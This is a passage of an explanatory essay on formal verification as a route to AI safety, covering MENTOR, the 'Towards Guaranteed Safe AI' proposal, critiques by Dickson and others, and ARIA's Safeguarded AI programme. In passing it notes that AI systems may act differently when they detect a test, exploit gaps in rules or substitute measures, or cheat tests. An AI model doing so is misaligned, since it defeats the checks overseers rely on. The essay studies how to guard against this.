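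A game like MENTOR's is the right tool for this problem because the environment chooses the result of each call. If the manager is an opponent in the game, the refund is unsafe until the approval arrives. But Anand and colleagues also describe a call as safe if a compliant run still exists after it, which is the weaker condition that Agent-C uses. They describe no separate check, before the agent begins, that a manual's duties are achievable.

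MENTOR tests the rules in another way as it writes them. One language model translates the manual into formulas, and a second generates example runs and labels each as permitted or forbidden. A program checks the formulas against these labels, and when they disagree, the models revise whichever they decide is wrong. The circular rules above would fail this test on any permitted example that opened a case, and a rule that was too weak would fail if it allowed a forbidden example. The test covers only the situations in the second model's examples. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence, not proof, that the formulas match the manual.

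It is hard to say how common such checks are elsewhere. Dantas and colleagues classify their 38 studies by what each contributes, when it checks the agent and which formal method it uses, but not by whether anyone tests the rules for consistency, vacuity or achievability. The closest case in their review is AgentProof, a tool that examines an agent's planned workflow before use. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval, but these are faults in the workflows, not in the rules. The lack of a category for checking rules suggests that such checks are not yet routine. This is weak evidence, since a later repeat of the reviewers' search found ten relevant studies that the first had missed.

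## Proposals for AI systems with formal safety guarantees

Agent-C and MENTOR check an agent's tool calls against a company's rules, but they don't show that the permitted calls have acceptable consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that developers of powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They think testing alone cannot meet such standards, because testers can miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

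### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof and otherwise with a bound on the probability of failure. "Safety" here covers any important requirement, including liveness properties.

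One of their more modest examples is an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave the same as the C program and to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model consists of restrictions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. At the other extreme, they imagine a system that designs climate interventions, which would be verified against a model of the climate.

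The AI proposes an action or a program, which takes effect only if a verifier approves it. It therefore doesn't matter how the developers built the AI or whether anyone understands how it works.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, the lowest grade is having none, followed by learned simulators that nobody can inspect, and then models that experts have audited or derived from physics. The highest grade also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A synthesis specification without assumptions comes close to this. Verifier grades run from 0 to 10. A strong guarantee needs at least 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked.

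### How the components compare with synthesis

This division predates the proposal. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes three inputs, which are a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that engineers write the environment model to make their assumptions explicit.

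| Reactive synthesis | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | World model | May contain probabilities and learned parts |
| Guarantees | Safety specification | May allow a small probability of failure |
| Realizability check | Verifier | Examines a proposed system, not whether any acceptable one exists |

The two-client arbiter illustrates the role of probabilities. Instead of assuming GF a, a designer could use the earlier training simulator as the world model, with access on with probability 0.1 at each step. A verifier could then certify that a request has at most a 1% chance of waiting longer than 44 steps. If the true probability of access is 0.05, that chance is about 10%. A designer who considers the two values equally likely can average the results, which gives about 6%. A designer with no basis for weighting them has to use the worse figure.

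Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. They suggest treating uncertainty about human behaviour as Knightian, because that behaviour is too complex to predict with a model that anyone could understand. The world model would allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check the specification against each of them, much as reactive synthesis does with the possible behaviours of the environment.

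The verifier resembles a model checker more than a realizability check. If it rejects everything the AI proposes, the developer can't tell from the rejections whether the AI is too weak or the specification is unrealizable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that a system is under no pressure to optimize further once it has done so. Developers would need something like a realizability check to confirm that a given specification meets this condition.

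An AI could also move the world into a state that the model does not cover. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification require the system to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. This requirement is like forbidding the robot to block its own door, and it depends on knowing where the model stops being reliable.

They also plan for world models that turn out to be wrong. In their example of a self-driving car, monitoring programs check the model's assumptions during the drive. If an assumption fails, a backup controller takes over, with a smaller specification and a model that assumes less. Standard synthesis does not provide for broken assumptions in this way. But an error in a probabilistic model can take a long time to detect. In the arbiter's model, a run of 44 steps without access has a probability of about 1%, so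 observing one would be only moderate evidence that the model is wrong.

### Can harm be specified?

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the proof would need an extremely detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues raise these difficulties themselves. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that a genuine photograph can become misinformation when someone posts it out of context, and that the developer cannot know in advance who will see it.

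Replacing harm with something easier to measure can also fail. The substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations, but a capable system that optimizes for the substitute can find situations where it doesn't. The robot that hid from calls did this on a small scale.

We cannot learn from synthesis practice whether anyone will be able to define harm, because its specifications concern grants, button presses and sensor readings, which their designers could represent with variables chosen in advance.

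One reply is that developers can often avoid defining the difficult concept. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an exact specification for a component that distinguishes people from other objects. They would specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This rule needs no definition of a person, but a car that never moves satisfies it vacuously, and a moving car can check it only with sensors that may miss an object. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Seshia co-authored, recommends the same approach.

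Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative requirements, which are stricter than safety requires but easier to state. One example is that the AI should have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such prohibitions are usually easier to write than a definition of harm, but a system can satisfy them by doing nothing. The developer would therefore also need duties like those in MENTOR.

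The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much the exact requirement matters. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly describes such proposals as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

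Dalrymple and colleagues propose to answer both broad and narrow questions, although a comment printed with Dickson's essay objects that they proposed to answer only the narrower ones. Dickson's objection applies to one of their examples, a system that bounds the risk of harm from any given sequence. It applies much less to another, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, defends the narrow version in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a responsible authority, and erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. The proof would then be about signatures and hardware rather than biology. The authority would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and the proof would not protect against the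 authority's mistakes.

Omohundro also points out that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that a computer could check whether a design obeys them. Another commenter replies that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could design one that did while obeying every rule.

Experience with reactive synthesis supports the commenter. Synthesis tools returned a robot that blocks its own door simply because the formulas allowed it. An AI designer could likewise exploit a gap in the rules without any bad intention. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. His approach would require proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, and someone would have to specify that class correctly.

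### Can the world be modelled?

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs concern symbols, while AI systems act in a world that no set of symbols fully describes. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software. These checks ruled out certain faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or an accident during the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

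Proponents reply that a world model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and can be conservative where knowledge is lacking. But Seshia and colleagues had already pointed out that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the relevant features of the environment. An overly conservative model, which allows too many behaviours, will also produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

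A cautious model of the environment can also make a specification unrealizable, as it did for the fire-fighting robot when people could appear on the porch. A fully conservative model for a car would let pedestrians step into the road at any moment, so a car moving at normal speed could not guarantee that it would never hit one. Its designers would have to restrict what pedestrians can do in the model, slow the car down or accept some probability of a collision.

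Seshia and colleagues recommend assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs and a human operator can understand, even if these are stronger than necessary. This at least makes a false assumption easier to notice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

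(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Shorter deployments are therefore safer, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Estimating ε is the harder problem. If the model omits something nobody has thought of, its developers may greatly underestimate how often it is wrong.

The first AMBA specification described a small digital system, yet it lacked several assumptions that were in ARM's manual. This is a reason to doubt that a narrow domain alone makes a model complete. But the bus had a fixed list of signals and a manual describing them, whereas traffic and human bodies have neither. Synthesis practice can therefore show that people omit things even under favourable conditions, but it can't show whether a model of an open environment could ever be good enough.

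Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The AMBA case supports this, because two groups interpreted the standard's rule about locked bursts differently and their formulas made the difference easy to see. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because such an AI needs to predict only whether its own plan will work, while a verifier needs a model that covers every relevant effect of whatever it approves.

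### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple set out to put these ideas into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, published in early 2024, had three parts. The first would produce languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would use machine learning to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only with a safety guarantee. The third would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

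ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on theory. These include work on combining different kinds of models and on certificates for temporal-logic properties of random systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for applications.

ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and shifted its focus mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

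Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved the £18 million to the software tools and is due to end in late 2027.

The new focus also avoids many of Dickson's objections, although ARIA does not give this as a reason. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can in principle win in "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending data to a machine. If a proof confines the program to its specified behaviour, the attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and physical leaks of information from this claim, and estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

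Two of the suggested projects concern AI directly. One would prove that every output of an AI system passes through a fixed series of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. It would not prove that the checks recognize harmful outputs, so it would not need a formal definition of harm. The other would confine an agent to the tools and files it has explicit permission to use, even if an attacker has taken control of it. Both resemble shields, and people would still have to decide what the checks and permissions should be.

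According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

### Who writes and checks the specifications?

Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its program correct in all cases. Such a proof helps only if the specification is good, unlike the sorting contract that accepts an empty list. Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

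According to the thesis, people and AI systems will write specifications together. Software should help experts express requirements they have never put into words, then show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues had similarly suggested that AI could criticize specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Such a case would help a reviewer who had overlooked a bad plan, but only if at least one candidate handles the case correctly.

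Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. The evidence so far is consistent with this, since language models still make errors when they translate longer requirements, and synthesis tools cannot detect a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

Some of the missing knowledge has to come from people who work in the field. One ARIA team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 professionals before modelling pharmaceutical supply chains. Some choices are political, such as how much risk is acceptable. ARIA has funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and other fields to work on how the programme connects with society. Ammann wants methods that let the people affected discuss acceptable risks and that combine their preferences fairly, and treats this as an open problem.

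For cybersecurity, the funded "blue teams" write the specifications themselves and describe the attacks they expect. ARIA judges the teams partly on how complete their specifications are and how realistic their attackers are, and requires them to publish the specifications and proofs. It also plans to hire an independent "red team" to attack each system. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the last week is for review.

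This arrangement fits what happened with the AMBA bus, where outside readers found errors in the specification and a second group supplied the missing assumptions. A successful attack on a verified system would show that the specification was incomplete, an assumption was false or the proof tools were faulty. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, since the red team has only one week per cycle and may have to test up to five systems at once.
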